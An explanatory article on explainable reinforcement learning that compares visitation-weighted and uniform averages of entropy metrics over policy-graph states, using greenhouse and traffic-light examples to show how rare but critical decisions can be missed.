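# Averaging explanation metrics over an agent's states when the decisions that matter are rare

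## States, policy graphs and uncertainty in a single state

Explainable reinforcement learning research aims to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a game-playing program or the driving system of a car. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, so that actions which lead to reward become more likely. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network, and nobody can read its reasons from the network's weights. Many researchers therefore treat the network as a closed box. They record what the agent does and build a much simpler model of its behaviour that a person can use to answer questions like "when does it brake?".

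There are many ways to simplify, so anyone who builds one such model can easily build several and must then choose between them. Experts can judge the answers, but they are not always available, and a number would make the comparison easier. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things such a number might measure: reliability, which is whether an explanation is factually correct about the agent, and interpretability, which is whether the person who receives it can understand and use it. A full breakdown of the agent's code would score very well on reliability but badly on interpretability.

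One situation is not enough to judge how reliable a model is. The agent may be easy to predict on an empty road and hard to predict at a junction, and a model that does well in one place may do badly in the other. The usual procedure is to compute a value for each situation and average the values.

### From a log to a graph

In an invented example, a controller runs the roof vent of a small greenhouse. Every three hours it reads the temperature, the humidity and the clock, then opens the vent, closes it, or waits (leaves it as it is). A state is a description of the situation at one such time step. The controller's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written P(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

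A raw state might be "17.3 °C, 71% humidity, 09:00". Raw states rarely repeat, so we can't learn much by counting them. A discretiser is a rule that maps detailed situations to a small set of simplified states. The one in this example uses only the temperature, labelling anything below 4 °C as Cold, anything above 26 °C as Hot, and anything between as Mild.

| Time | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
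| 06:00 | Mild, open | Mild, open |
| 09:00 | Mild, wait | Mild, wait |
| 12:00 | Hot, open | Hot, open |
| 15:00 | Hot, open | Hot, open |
| 18:00 | Hot, open | Hot, open |
| 21:00 | Mild, close | Mild, close |
| 00:00 | Mild, wait | Mild, wait |
| 03:00 | Cold, close | Cold, open |

The greenhouse is Mild again at 06:00 on the third day, which completes sixteen steps. The visitation probability of a state, P(s), is the share of time steps the agent spends in it. Here P(s) is 8/16 = 0.5 for Mild, 6/16 = 0.375 for Hot and 2/16 = 0.125 for Cold.

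A policy graph is a model of the agent built by counting entries in a log like this one. Its nodes are the simplified states. Each edge represents an action and the state that followed, and is labelled with the share of visits to the starting state in which that pair occurred.

| State | Action | Next state | Count | Share of visits to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | open | Mild | 2 | 0.25 |
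| Mild | close | Mild | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mild | wait | Hot | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mild | wait | Cold | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hot | open | Hot | 4 | 0.67 |
| Hot | open | Mild | 2 | 0.33 |
| Cold | close | Mild | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cold | open | Mild | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is P(s′,a|s), the probability that an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. It is the product of the agent's policy, P(a|s), and P(s′|s,a), which describes how the environment responds and which researchers call a world model. The graph also relies on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on earlier ones. This is false in the greenhouse. The graph allows the sequence Cold, Mild, Cold, Mild with no warm afternoon in between, because it treats a Mild reading at 09:00 and a Mild reading at midnight as the same state.

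The approach goes back to Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). They wanted robots to describe their own control policies and answer questions from human co-workers. They applied the approach to hand-written conditional logic and to learned controllers, including deep reinforcement learning. People chose the features used to describe each state.

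*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) automated that choice. Its algorithm groups recorded situations by the action the agent took, then repeatedly splits each group on the feature that most affects the agent's estimate of future reward, until no feature has much effect. The algorithm needs access to that estimate and a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation. On artificial production tasks with between 32 and about a billion states, the number of graph nodes grew more slowly than the number of items in the task, while the number of raw states grew exponentially.

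Policy graphs remain a fairly small line of work. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted nine that replace an opaque policy with a graph, compared with seventeen that use a decision tree. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) built a policy graph from recordings of real driving, using a discretiser with eleven features, including speed, steering and whether a pedestrian is ahead. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) attaches hypothesised goals to the graph, and *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) is extending that work to agents that pursue several goals at once. In *SIA* (2026), a tool for agents that control communication networks, the nodes are symbolic actions instead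 of states.

### Entropy in one state

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define three entropies for each state of a policy graph.

```
H(s)   = − Σ(a,s′)  P(s′,a|s) · log₂ P(s′,a|s)

H_a(s) = − Σ(a)  P(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s)

H_w(s) = − Σ(a)  P(a|s) · Σ(s′)  P(s′|s,a) · log₂ P(s′|s,a)
```

State entropy, H(s), is the uncertainty about the next action and the resulting state together. Action entropy, H_a(s), is the uncertainty about the action alone. Next-state entropy, H_w(s), is the uncertainty that remains about the resulting state once the action is known, averaged over the actions the agent takes. State entropy is the sum of the other two, H(s) = H_a(s) + H_w(s), because P(s′,a|s) is the product of P(a|s) and P(s′|s,a), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

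In the Mild state the controller opens the vent on a quarter of visits, closes it on a quarter and waits on half. The action entropy is

```
H_a(Mild) = 0.25 · 2 + 0.25 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5 bits
```

After "open" and "close", the next state is always Mild, so those actions add nothing to next-state entropy. After "wait", the next state is Hot half the time and Cold half the time, which gives one bit of entropy. The controller waits on half its visits.

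```
H_w(Mild) = 0.25 · 0 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 bits
```

State entropy is then 2 bits. The table of counts gives the same figure, since Mild has four equally likely outcomes and log₂ 4 = 2. For Hot, action entropy is 0 and next-state entropy is about 0.92. For Cold, action entropy is 1 and next-state entropy is 0.

### What a low value means, and what it leaves out

If the action entropy of a state is zero, anyone who knows the state knows what the agent will do. For example, "When it is hot, the controller opens the vent" is true of every Hot reading in the log. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an ideal graph in which the current state fixes both the next action and the next state. Explanations drawn from such a graph would be entirely reliable, and a policy derived from it could replace the agent. They expect such graphs only in toy problems and use entropy to measure how far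 a graph is from this ideal.

High action entropy can arise because the agent acts at random or because the discretiser discards information the agent uses, and the value alone doesn't show which. An agent that picked evenly among the three vent actions would have an action entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, in every state, and no discretiser could lower it. Suppose instead that the controller always opens the vent when humidity passes 90%, and the second night was damp. Then the controller's two Cold readings were different situations with a definite action in each, and the one bit of entropy arises only because the discretiser ignores humidity. The 1.5 bits in Mild appear to have a similar cause, because the hour determines the action in the log.

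Adding humidity and the hour to the discretiser would remove this uncertainty, but it would also add nodes, making the graph harder to read and leaving fewer observations for each node. Extra detail also tends to raise next-state entropy (H_w), because there are more possible next states. The hour is an exception because it advances predictably. A discretiser that put all sixteen steps into a single state would bring next-state entropy to exactly zero, but action entropy (H_a) would be 1.42 bits, and the whole explanation would be that the controller opens the vent 56% of the time. A low H_w therefore doesn't make a graph good by itself, and most of the discussion of graph quality concerns H_a.

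Topin and Veloso's construction first sorts situations by action, so each node has exactly one action and zero action entropy. H_a therefore cannot be used to choose between two graphs built this way.

The more serious limitation is that entropy does not measure the consequences of an action. The seedlings do equally well in Mild weather whatever the controller does with the vent, but an open vent in the Cold state freezes them. Yet Mild has the higher action entropy, 1.5 bits compared with 1 for Cold, so someone looking for the worst-explained state would start with the one where the explanation matters least. The graph does not show the difference either. On the second night the controller opened the vent and the seedlings froze, but three hours later the reading was Mild, just as it was after the night when the vent stayed shut. The two edges out of Cold therefore differ only in the name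 of the action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make the general point that a policy graph holds no information on how critical a decision is, and that the entropy measures give equal weight to uncertainty about the action in every state.

Low action entropy does not mean that the agent behaves well. A controller that opened the vent on every cold night would have zero action entropy in Cold and would lose the seedlings every time. The explanation "it opens the vent when it is cold" would still be reliable, and it would be useful to whoever had to repair the controller.

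### Surrogates and the reward gap

Another way to test a policy graph is to run a surrogate, an agent that chooses its actions by sampling from the graph. The surrogate maps the current situation to a simplified state s, looks up P(a|s) in the graph and draws an action with those probabilities. (Saulières uses "surrogate model" for the graph itself.) The reward gap compares how much reward the original agent and the surrogate collect on average over episodes of T steps.

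```
ΔR(T) = E[total reward of the original] − E[total reward of the surrogate]
```

The reasoning is that the features needed to explain the agent's actions are also the ones needed to act well, so a surrogate that loses a lot of reward probably lacks something important. A negative gap, where the surrogate earns more reward than the original, is also a warning, because the graph has then captured some other policy. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the gap as above but seem to reverse its sign in their results. One entry is −107.99 for an agent from a pair that earned 107.99 on average, which fits only if the surrogate earned nothing and they subtracted the original's reward from the surrogate's.

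A near-zero gap in success rate doesn't show that a surrogate behaves like the original agent. Domenech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, describe an earlier test on Cartpole, a standard task in which the agent slides a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. The original agent succeeded in 78.65% of runs and the surrogate in 78.16%, while an agent acting at random never did. But the correlation between the two agents' average movements was only 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole. The surrogate also had an unusual number of failures around steps 25 to 50, which the researchers attribute to the simplified states.

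In the greenhouse, the original controller opens the vent on cold nights only if they are damp. The surrogate does not represent humidity and opens the vent at random on half of all cold nights. If half the cold nights are damp, and an open vent does equal damage on damp and dry nights, both lose the same number of seedlings on average. The reward gap from those nights is then zero, even though the graph has missed the controller's rule. Action entropy does reveal the problem, because it is one bit in the Cold state.

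Unlike entropy, the reward gap reflects frozen seedlings, provided the reward includes them. But computing it requires running the surrogate in the environment and knowing the reward, and an outside auditor may be able to do neither. The gap is also a single figure for whole episodes, so a gap of five points could mean many small errors in Mild weather or one bad error on a cold night. The entropies give a separate value for each state until someone averages them.

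## What the visitation-weighted and uniform averages measure

Comparing two policy graphs usually requires reducing the values for all n states of each graph to a single number. The visitation-weighted average counts each state in proportion to the time the agent spends in it, while the uniform average counts all states equally.

```
Visitation-weighted average = Σ(s) P(s) · H(s)

Uniform average             = (1/n) · Σ(s) H(s)
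```

H(s) can be any of the three entropies, or any other metric that has a value in each state. For the greenhouse controller, whose action entropy is 1.5 bits in Mild, 0 in Hot and 1 in Cold, the averages are

```
Weighted = 0.5 · 1.5 + 0.375 · 0 + 0.125 · 1 = 0.875 bits

Uniform  = (1.5 + 0 + 1) / 3                 = 0.833 bits
```

The two averages are close, but the Cold state, where a wrong action freezes the seedlings, accounts for one seventh of the visitation-weighted average and two fifths of the uniform one.

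### A random time step and a random node

The weighted average of action entropy is a standard quantity in information theory, the conditional entropy of the action given the state, written H(A|S). Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defines conditional entropy as the entropy of one variable for each value of another, averaged with the probabilities of those values. Since P(s,a) = P(s) · P(a|s), the two forms are the same:

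```
H(A|S) = − Σ(s,a) P(s,a) · log₂ P(a|s)

       = Σ(s) P(s) · [ − Σ(a) P(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s) ]

       = Σ(s) P(s) · H_a(s)
```

H(A|S) is the expected uncertainty of someone who is told the controller's simplified state at a random time step and asked to predict its action. We can calculate it from the log by giving each action a surprise of −log₂ P(a|s) and averaging over all steps. The eight Mild steps add up to 12 bits, the six Hot steps to 0 and the two Cold steps to 2, for a total of 14 bits over 16 steps, or 0.875 bits per step. Someone who did not know the state would face 1.42 bits per step, so the graph removes a little over a third of the uncertainty about the controller's actions.

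A result in bits per step depends on how the log divides time. If the controller took twice as many readings on hot afternoons, the log would have 12 Hot steps instead of 6, and the weighted average would drop to 14/22, or 0.64 bits, even though the vent would behave the same way. Shannon also gives a version per unit of time, which multiplies the entropy per step by the number of steps in that unit. By this measure, both logs come to 7 bits a day, because the extra readings are perfectly predictable. The uniform average is 0.833 bits for both logs.

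The uniform average is the average uncertainty at a node drawn at random from the graph, which is what a person would typically find when reading the graph node by node. It would equal H(A|S) for an imaginary agent that kept each node's action probabilities but spent equal time in every node. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) treats the choice of weights as an explicit setting. It averages the error that a simplification introduces over a distribution that may come from stored experience, the agent's visits or the researcher's own design, and equal weights would be an example of the last.

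Visitation weights depend on both the agent's policy and its environment. Abel (2020) points out in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent changes its policy, it also changes how often it reaches each state, so no fixed set of weights describes an agent that is still learning. In the greenhouse, a milder climate would reduce the Cold state's weight even if the controller followed the same rules.

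The uniform average is less sensitive to such changes, but they can still affect it. In the earlier example, the controller's response to cold depends on humidity, which the graph leaves out. If damp nights fall from half of all cold nights to a tenth, the Cold node's entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and the uniform average drops from 0.83 to 0.66. Equal weighting removes the effect of how often the agent visits each node, but the mix of situations within a node still affects the average because P(a|s) is computed from counts.

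### The gap between the averages

Subtracting one formula from the other gives

```
Weighted − uniform = Σ(s) (P(s) − 1/n) · H(s)
```

The differences P(s) − 1/n add up to zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do n copies of 1/n. We can therefore subtract any constant from H(s) without changing the result. If the constant is the uniform average itself, H̄, then

```
Weighted − uniform = Σ(s) (P(s) − 1/n) · (H(s) − H̄) = n · Cov(P, H)
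```

where Cov(P, H) is the covariance of visitation probability and entropy across the nodes. It is positive if the agent tends to spend more time in the states where it is harder to predict. In the greenhouse, Mild adds 0.25 to the gap because it is both common and uncertain, Cold takes away 0.208 because it is uncertain but rare, and Hot adds nothing. That leaves 0.042 bits.

Economists use the same identity to study productivity. An industry's productivity, with each firm weighted by its market share, equals the plain average across firms plus a term for the covariance between share and productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, credit this identity to a 1996 paper by Olley and Pakes. Their covariance omits the usual division by the number of firms, so the factor n appears here but not in their formula.

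The two averages agree if the agent visits every node equally often or if every node has the same entropy. Otherwise they agree only when the positive and negative terms in their difference cancel, as they nearly do in the greenhouse. At the other extreme, the gap can approach (1 − 1/n) times the highest node entropy. This can happen if the agent spends almost all its time in the only node with any uncertainty, which makes the visitation-weighted average higher, or in the only node with none, which makes the uniform average higher.

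The identity also shows when the two averages rank a pair of graphs in opposite orders. The difference between the graphs' weighted averages equals the difference between their uniform averages plus the difference in n · Cov(P, H). The ranking reverses when the difference in n · Cov(P, H) has the opposite sign to the difference in uniform averages and is larger in magnitude.

### Splitting a node and refining a discretiser

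Suppose an analyst divides a node s into k copies in which the agent has identical action probabilities. The copies share the visits to the old node, so their visitation probabilities add up to P(s). Each has the old entropy, h, and together they contribute

```
P₁ · h + P₂ · h + … + P_k · h = P(s) · h
```

to the weighted average, exactly as before. The uniform average had n terms and now has n + k − 1, and the extra terms all equal h. It changes by

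```
(k − 1) · (h − H̄) / (n + k − 1)
```

so it moves towards h, and stays put only if h already equals the average. The greenhouse log allows this in both directions. The controller opens the vent at every Hot reading, so we can replace the Hot node with six nodes, one for each combination of day and hour. The uniform average falls from 0.83 to 0.31 bits. If we instead split Mild by day, each half has the same mix of actions as the whole, and the uniform average rises to exactly 1 bit. Neither split tells anyone anything new about what the controller will do, and the weighted average is 0.875 throughout.

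Refining a discretiser usually does add information, because the agent behaves differently in different parts of an old node. Let S be the state under the coarse discretiser and T the state under a finer one, with every fine node t lying inside a single coarse node s. Refinement cannot raise the true H(A|S), and the proof needs only one general fact. Shannon shows that the entropy of two variables together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. It also equals the entropy of the first plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first. Put together, these mean that learning one variable never raises the average uncertainty about the other. Inside a coarse node, the variable we learn is which fine node the agent is in, so

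```
H_a(s) ≥ Σ(t in s) P(t|s) · H_a(t)
```

Multiplying by P(s) and adding over all coarse nodes gives

```
H(A|S) ≥ Σ(t) P(t) · H_a(t) = H(A|T)
```

The two sides are equal only if all the visited parts of each node have the same action probabilities, as identical copies do. The result covers only action entropy, and next-state entropy can still rise under either average.

The uniform average has no such guarantee. For example, a second controller might always wait in calm weather, which is 90% of the time, and in wind either wait or close the vent with equal probability. If the discretiser leaves out wind, there is one node, in which the controller closes the vent on 5% of visits, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the discretiser includes wind, there are two nodes, Calm with 0 bits and Windy with 1 bit, and their uniform average is 0.5 bits.

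| Discretiser | Nodes | Weighted average | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without wind | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| With wind | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The finer graph is more informative because it shows that the controller is certain in calm weather and that all the uncertainty comes from wind. But an analyst who picked the graph with the lower uniform average would leave wind out. Someone who only wanted a warning that an unpredictable state exists might still find the 0.50 more useful than the 0.10.

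Adding detail to the graph never raises the weighted average, so minimising it gives the analyst no reason to stop. A short log makes this worse because any node with a single visit has zero entropy. The analyst therefore needs a separate limit on the size of the graph.

### How much a critical state counts

A critical state is one in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, however often the state occurs. A critical state c has weight P(c) in the weighted average and 1/n in the uniform average, so the uniform average gives it more weight only if P(c) is below 1/n.

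In the three-node greenhouse graph, Cold has a weight of 0.125 in the visitation-weighted average and 0.333 in the uniform average. Splitting Hot into six nodes gives the graph eight nodes, and Cold then has a weight of 0.125 in both averages. Splitting Mild or Hot further would push Cold's uniform weight below 0.125. Splitting Cold would raise its total uniform weight, since each part would count as a full node. The influence of cold nights on the uniform average therefore depends on how finely the graph divides them compared with everything else. Their total weight in the visitation-weighted average is always the share of time steps that are cold.

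Even where the uniform average gives a critical state more weight, that weight may still be too small. For example, three models might describe the same agent on a graph with one critical node and nine harmless ones. Model 1 leaves one bit of uncertainty in the critical node and none elsewhere. Model 2 leaves none in the critical node and one bit in each harmless node. Model 3 leaves none in the critical node and 0.05 bits in each harmless node. Model 1 is the worst of the three for anyone who cares about the critical decision.

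| | Critical node | Each harmless node | Uniform average | Weighted, P(c) = 0.01 | Weighted, P(c) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The uniform averages of Models 1 and 2 are 0.1 and 0.9, so the worse model scores much higher. If the agent is in the critical state 1% of the time, weighting by visits widens the gap. Dropping P(s) raises the critical node's weight tenfold, to 10%, but the nine harmless nodes still make up the other 90%.

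Dropping P(s) does help with Model 3, which has a lower uniform average than Model 1 but a higher weighted average when P(c) is 0.01. At that P(c), any model with no uncertainty in the critical node has a lower uniform average than Model 1 if its harmless nodes have less than 0.11 bits each, but a lower weighted average only if they have less than about 0.01 bits each. Between those limits, only the uniform average leads to the right choice of model.

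Critical states can also be common. If the agent spends 60% of its time in the critical state, the visitation-weighted average correctly ranks Model 2 above Model 1, but the uniform average still ranks them in the wrong order. The uniform average depends on the size of the graph. With 100 nodes, one bit in the critical node would add only 0.01 to it, as much as it would add to the visitation-weighted average when P(c) is 0.01.

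### Who uses which average

The best-known use of the uniform average for policy graphs is in CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), a method that builds a graph and labels its nodes in plain English. McCalmon, Le and colleagues introduced the method in *CAPS* (2022). Liu, McCalmon and colleagues extended it in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023) and kept the same rule for choosing the nodes.

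CAPS records no more than 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour. It then grows a decision tree that separates the recorded points from artificial points scattered evenly among them, which leaves the real points in natural clusters. Each cluster becomes a node. Cutting the tree at different heights l gives coarser or finer sets of clusters, C(l), and CAPS chooses the height that minimises

```
ζ(C(l)) + (1/|C(l)|) · Σ(c) H(Π(c)) + α · |C(l)|
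```

Here |C(l)| is the number of clusters, and Π(c), the cluster policy, gives the share of situations in cluster c in which the agent takes each action. The middle term is therefore the uniform average of action entropy over clusters. The first term, ζ, is a value error, the squared difference between the agent's average estimate of future reward in a cluster and the discounted estimate for the clusters that come next, also averaged uniformly over clusters. The last term is a penalty of α for every node.

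McCalmon and colleagues want low entropy so that the end user can see clearly which action the agent will take in each cluster, and they penalise size because people struggle to read large graphs. Both reasons are about making the graph easy to read. An unpredictable node confuses a reader even if the agent rarely reaches it, so equal weights make some sense for this purpose.

The size penalty also limits the gain from splitting predictable nodes. Leaving the value error aside, adding a zero-entropy node to a graph with n nodes lowers the entropy term by H̄/(n + 1), which is worthwhile only if that reduction exceeds α. The tree restricts the options further, since CAPS can choose only among its levels. The objective has a drawback, though, because the value error grows with the square of the rewards while the entropy doesn't depend on them. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the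 agent's best behaviour unchanged but make the value error a hundred times larger, which could change the chosen graph.

McCalmon and colleagues weight by visits when they test their graphs. Their fidelity score is the share of the agent's actions that match the graph's prediction over about 2,000 simulated time steps, so common states dominate it. Their user study comes closer to equal weighting. They asked online workers to find the matching node and predict the next action for three hand-picked moments from Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a CAPS graph, 70% of responses had both right, compared with 16% for the next best kind of graph. (The 80% and 10% in the abstract come from the twenty longest responses for each method.) They also tried graphs of different sizes and found that the size CAPS selects combines good comprehension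 with low entropy. This supports trading off entropy against size, but it doesn't test equal weights against visitation weights.

Researchers who want to predict or reproduce behaviour tend to weight states by visits. Abel asks how many simplified states a learner needs to make decisions similar to an expert's. He measures how far the learner's action probabilities diverge from the expert's in each state, then averages these divergences with weights based on how often the expert visits the state. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a hypothesised goal predicts an agent's actions. It defines a policy's entropy as the expected entropy of its decisions, given the information available for each.

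Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues likewise take the expectation under P(s) for all three of their entropies. That suits their ideal of a graph that could replace the agent, since a replacement has to act at every time step, and most time steps fall in common states. But they note that the CAPS researchers leave out P(s), and say this "can be a desirable change" because in some problems the choice of action is critical only in certain unlikely states. They also warn that leaving it out biases the result heavily towards infrequent states, and that corrections of this kind become unreliable when they don't suit the problem. Their example is an agent at a traffic light that is almost never green.

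## A traffic-light example in which the two averages disagree

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues constructed a small example in which action entropy leads an analyst to the wrong policy graph. They start from the premise that most real agents can choose freely in most states, so being certain about their behaviour matters in only a few states. In the example, an agent at a traffic light can go up, left, down or right at each time step, and its choice has no effect on the next colour.

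| Light | Share of time steps | What the agent does | Reward for going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 50% | Always left | None |
| Red | 45% | Left, down or right, a third each | Negative |
| Green | 5% | Always up | Positive |

Every other action has a reward of zero, so the agent's policy is optimal. The researchers don't give the size of the rewards. The calculations here use 1 for going up on green and −1 for going up on red, with the colour drawn independently at each step.

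A graph with one node per colour would capture this agent's policy exactly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare two coarser graphs with two nodes each. Graph A merges red and yellow and keeps green separate. Graph B merges yellow and green and keeps red separate. They call A's discretiser "smart" and B's "lousy", because B merges green, the only colour on which going up is rewarded, with yellow.

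### Action entropy in the two graphs

In graph A, the agent goes left on every yellow step and a third of red steps, so it goes left on 65% of all steps. The merged node covers 95% of steps, so the probability of left within it is 0.65/0.95.

```
Graph A

Red or yellow    P(s) = 0.95    left 0.6842, down 0.1579, right 0.1579
                 H_a = 0.6842 · 0.5475 + 2 · 0.1579 · 2.6630 = 1.216

Green            P(s) = 0.05    up 1
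                 H_a = 0

Graph B

Yellow or green  P(s) = 0.55    left 0.9091, up 0.0909
                 H_a = 0.9091 · 0.1375 + 0.0909 · 3.4594 = 0.439

Red              P(s) = 0.45    left 1/3, down 1/3, right 1/3
                 H_a = log₂ 3 = 1.585
```

The averages follow directly.

```
Weighted, A = 0.95 · 1.2155 + 0.05 · 0      = 1.155 bits
Weighted, B = 0.55 · 0.4395 + 0.45 · 1.5850 = 0.955 bits

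Uniform, A  = (1.2155 + 0) / 2              = 0.608 bits
Uniform, B  = (0.4395 + 1.5850) / 2         = 1.012 bits
```

Lower is better, so B looks better under the visitation-weighted average and A under the uniform one. The covariance term explains the reversal. In A, the agent spends nearly all its time in the only uncertain node, so the weighted average is 0.547 bits above the uniform one. In B, it is 0.057 bits below.

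The paper prints 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B, but its stated formula and probabilities give 1.155 and 0.955. A is still higher than B, so the argument holds. A different logarithm base can't explain the difference, because it would leave the ratio of A to B at 1.21, and the printed ratio is 1.25. The printed 0.71 matches the contribution of B's red node alone, 0.45 · 1.585. Or the researchers may have used other probabilities, since they offer theirs only as an example. A light that was yellow 66% of the time, red 29% and green 5% would give 0.89 and 0.72.

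### What the surrogates earn

A's surrogate always goes up on green and never on red or yellow, so it earns 0.05 per step, the same as the original agent. On yellow, the original always goes left, while the surrogate goes down or right about a third of the time, but this doesn't lower its reward.

B's surrogate doesn't distinguish green from yellow and goes up on one step in eleven on either colour. It therefore earns 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, per step, which is 91% less than the original. The original gets through a green light once every 20 steps on average, and B's surrogate once every 220. The surrogate never goes up on red, because B gives red its own node and the agent never went up there.

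The reward gap is also an average over time steps in which green has a weight of only 5%, yet A comes out clearly ahead. Weighting by visits is therefore not enough on its own to obscure the importance of the green light. The problem comes from combining those weights with entropy, which does not measure how much is at stake in a decision.

### Where the bits come from

The graph with one node per colour has a weighted average of 0.713 bits, all of it from red. Subtracting this from the averages for A and B gives the number of bits each merger adds.

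```
Merging red and yellow   = 1.155 − 0.713 = 0.442 bits
Merging yellow and green = 0.955 − 0.713 = 0.242 bits
```

Yellow and green have no actions in common, so merging them loses a perfect rule for telling left from up. But green makes up only one eleventh of the merged node, so someone who always expected "left" there would rarely be wrong. Red and yellow share an action, but they are about equally common, so merging them makes prediction harder on most steps.

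B's lower weighted average therefore correctly reflects average surprise, but it doesn't even settle which graph is better for prediction. If an observer always guesses the most likely action, the observer is right on 70% of steps with A (left on all yellow steps and a third of red ones, and up on green) and 65% with B. This score also weights states by visits, but it favours A. That is partly luck, because it depends on "left" being one of the agent's choices on red. If the agent chose only between down and right on red, the observer would be right on 55% of steps with A and 72.5% with B.

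As green becomes rarer, B looks better under the weighted average, but its surrogate performs worse. If yellow and red keep their 50:45 ratio, B has the lower weighted average whenever the light is green less than about 11% of the time. At 1% green, merging yellow and green adds only 0.07 bits to the weighted average, but B's surrogate collects less than 2% of the available reward.

Much of the entropy in these graphs comes from which harmless turn the agent makes. We can remove it by counting left, down and right as a single action, "not up". Graph A then has no action entropy, while B has a weighted average of 0.242 bits and a uniform average of 0.220 bits. A now scores better on both averages. But we could choose this grouping only because we already knew that going up was the one action with consequences.

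### A third way to merge the colours

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare only A and B, but a third graph, C, can be made by merging red and green and keeping yellow separate. This is the worst choice for an agent approaching the light. In the merged node, the agent goes up on 10% of steps and takes each of the other actions on 30%, which gives an entropy of 1.895 bits. Both nodes have a visitation probability of 0.5, so the two averages are equal. The surrogate goes up on 10% of both green and red lights, and loses more than it gains.

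| Graph | Weighted average | Uniform average | Surrogate's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node per colour | 0.713 | 0.528 | 0.05 |
| A: red and yellow merged | 1.155 | 0.608 | 0.05 |
| B: yellow and green merged | 0.955 | 1.012 | 0.0045 |
| C: red and green merged | 0.948 | 0.948 | −0.04 |

The weighted average ranks the two-node graphs in the reverse of their order by reward. The uniform average puts A in the correct place but ranks C ahead of B, even though C's surrogate drives through red lights and B's never does.

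State entropy, which adds uncertainty about the next node, favours A over B under both averages. The weighted average is 1.441 bits for A and 1.948 for B, and the uniform average is 0.894 for A and 2.005 for B. A scores lower because its next node is "red or yellow" 95% of the time and so is easy to guess, which has little to do with the green light's importance. A graph that put all three colours in a single node would also have a weighted state entropy of 1.441 bits, though its surrogate would go up on 5% of red lights. Graphs B and C also tie on the weighted average, at 1.948 bits.

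### Reversing the uniform average

The uniform average puts A ahead of B, but an irrelevant detail in the discretiser can reverse this. Suppose A's discretiser also records how many steps have passed since the last green light, with the values one to five and "six or more". Green is still one node, but the red-or-yellow node becomes six. Because the colours are independent draws, the time since the last green doesn't help predict the agent's action, so all six nodes have the same action probabilities as the original red-or-yellow node. The uniform average therefore moves towards the entropy of these six nodes, by the general rule for splitting nodes.

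```
Uniform, A with six copies = (6 · 1.2155 + 0) / 7 = 1.042 bits
```

This is above B's 1.012, so B now looks better under both averages. The agent hasn't changed, A's surrogate still earns 0.05 per step, and A's weighted average is still 1.155. Even five copies would be enough, since they would raise A's uniform average to 1.013.

The same trick can lower B's uniform average. If B's discretiser records the time since the last red light, the yellow-or-green node can become six nodes of 0.439 bits each, and the average drops to 0.603, just below the original A's 0.608. A penalty on the number of nodes, like the one in CAPS, would cancel B's narrow win. In the earlier comparison, the penalty would make things worse, because A was the graph with the extra nodes.

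These reversals depend on splitting some nodes more than others. If a discretiser recorded a coin toss at every step, every node would split into two identical nodes and the uniform average would stay the same. But many ordinary features, such as the time since the last green, apply only in some situations, and an analyst who adds one may not notice that it has changed the weights.

### Averaging only over critical states

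Another option is to leave the harmless states out of the average, which requires a rule for finding the critical ones. Liu and colleagues use low entropy as the sign, on the idea that an agent becomes decisive when its choice matters. They average the agent's own entropy over the states in each node and highlight the tenth of nodes with the lowest averages.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a rule of this kind can fail at the red light. The agent has zero entropy on yellow and green and 1.585 bits on red. A low-entropy rule would mark yellow as critical, where nothing is at stake, and miss red, where one of the four actions reduces reward. The agent always avoids that action, but its entropy on red is high because it spreads its choices among three equally good alternatives. In graph B, the rule would highlight the yellow-or-green node, which contains a critical state but is yellow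 ten times out of eleven.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) gives the low-entropy definition and a second one, in which a state is critical if acting at random there leads to a much worse result than acting optimally. The paper reports that the second definition was more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of its environment to keep its entropy high. The second definition would pick out red as well as green, but it requires knowing the value of each action.

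### How often this might happen

This constructed example shows that a graph with lower average action entropy does not always better preserve the decisions that matter, whichever of the two averages is used. If going up were rewarded on yellow instead of green, every entropy in the example would stay the same.

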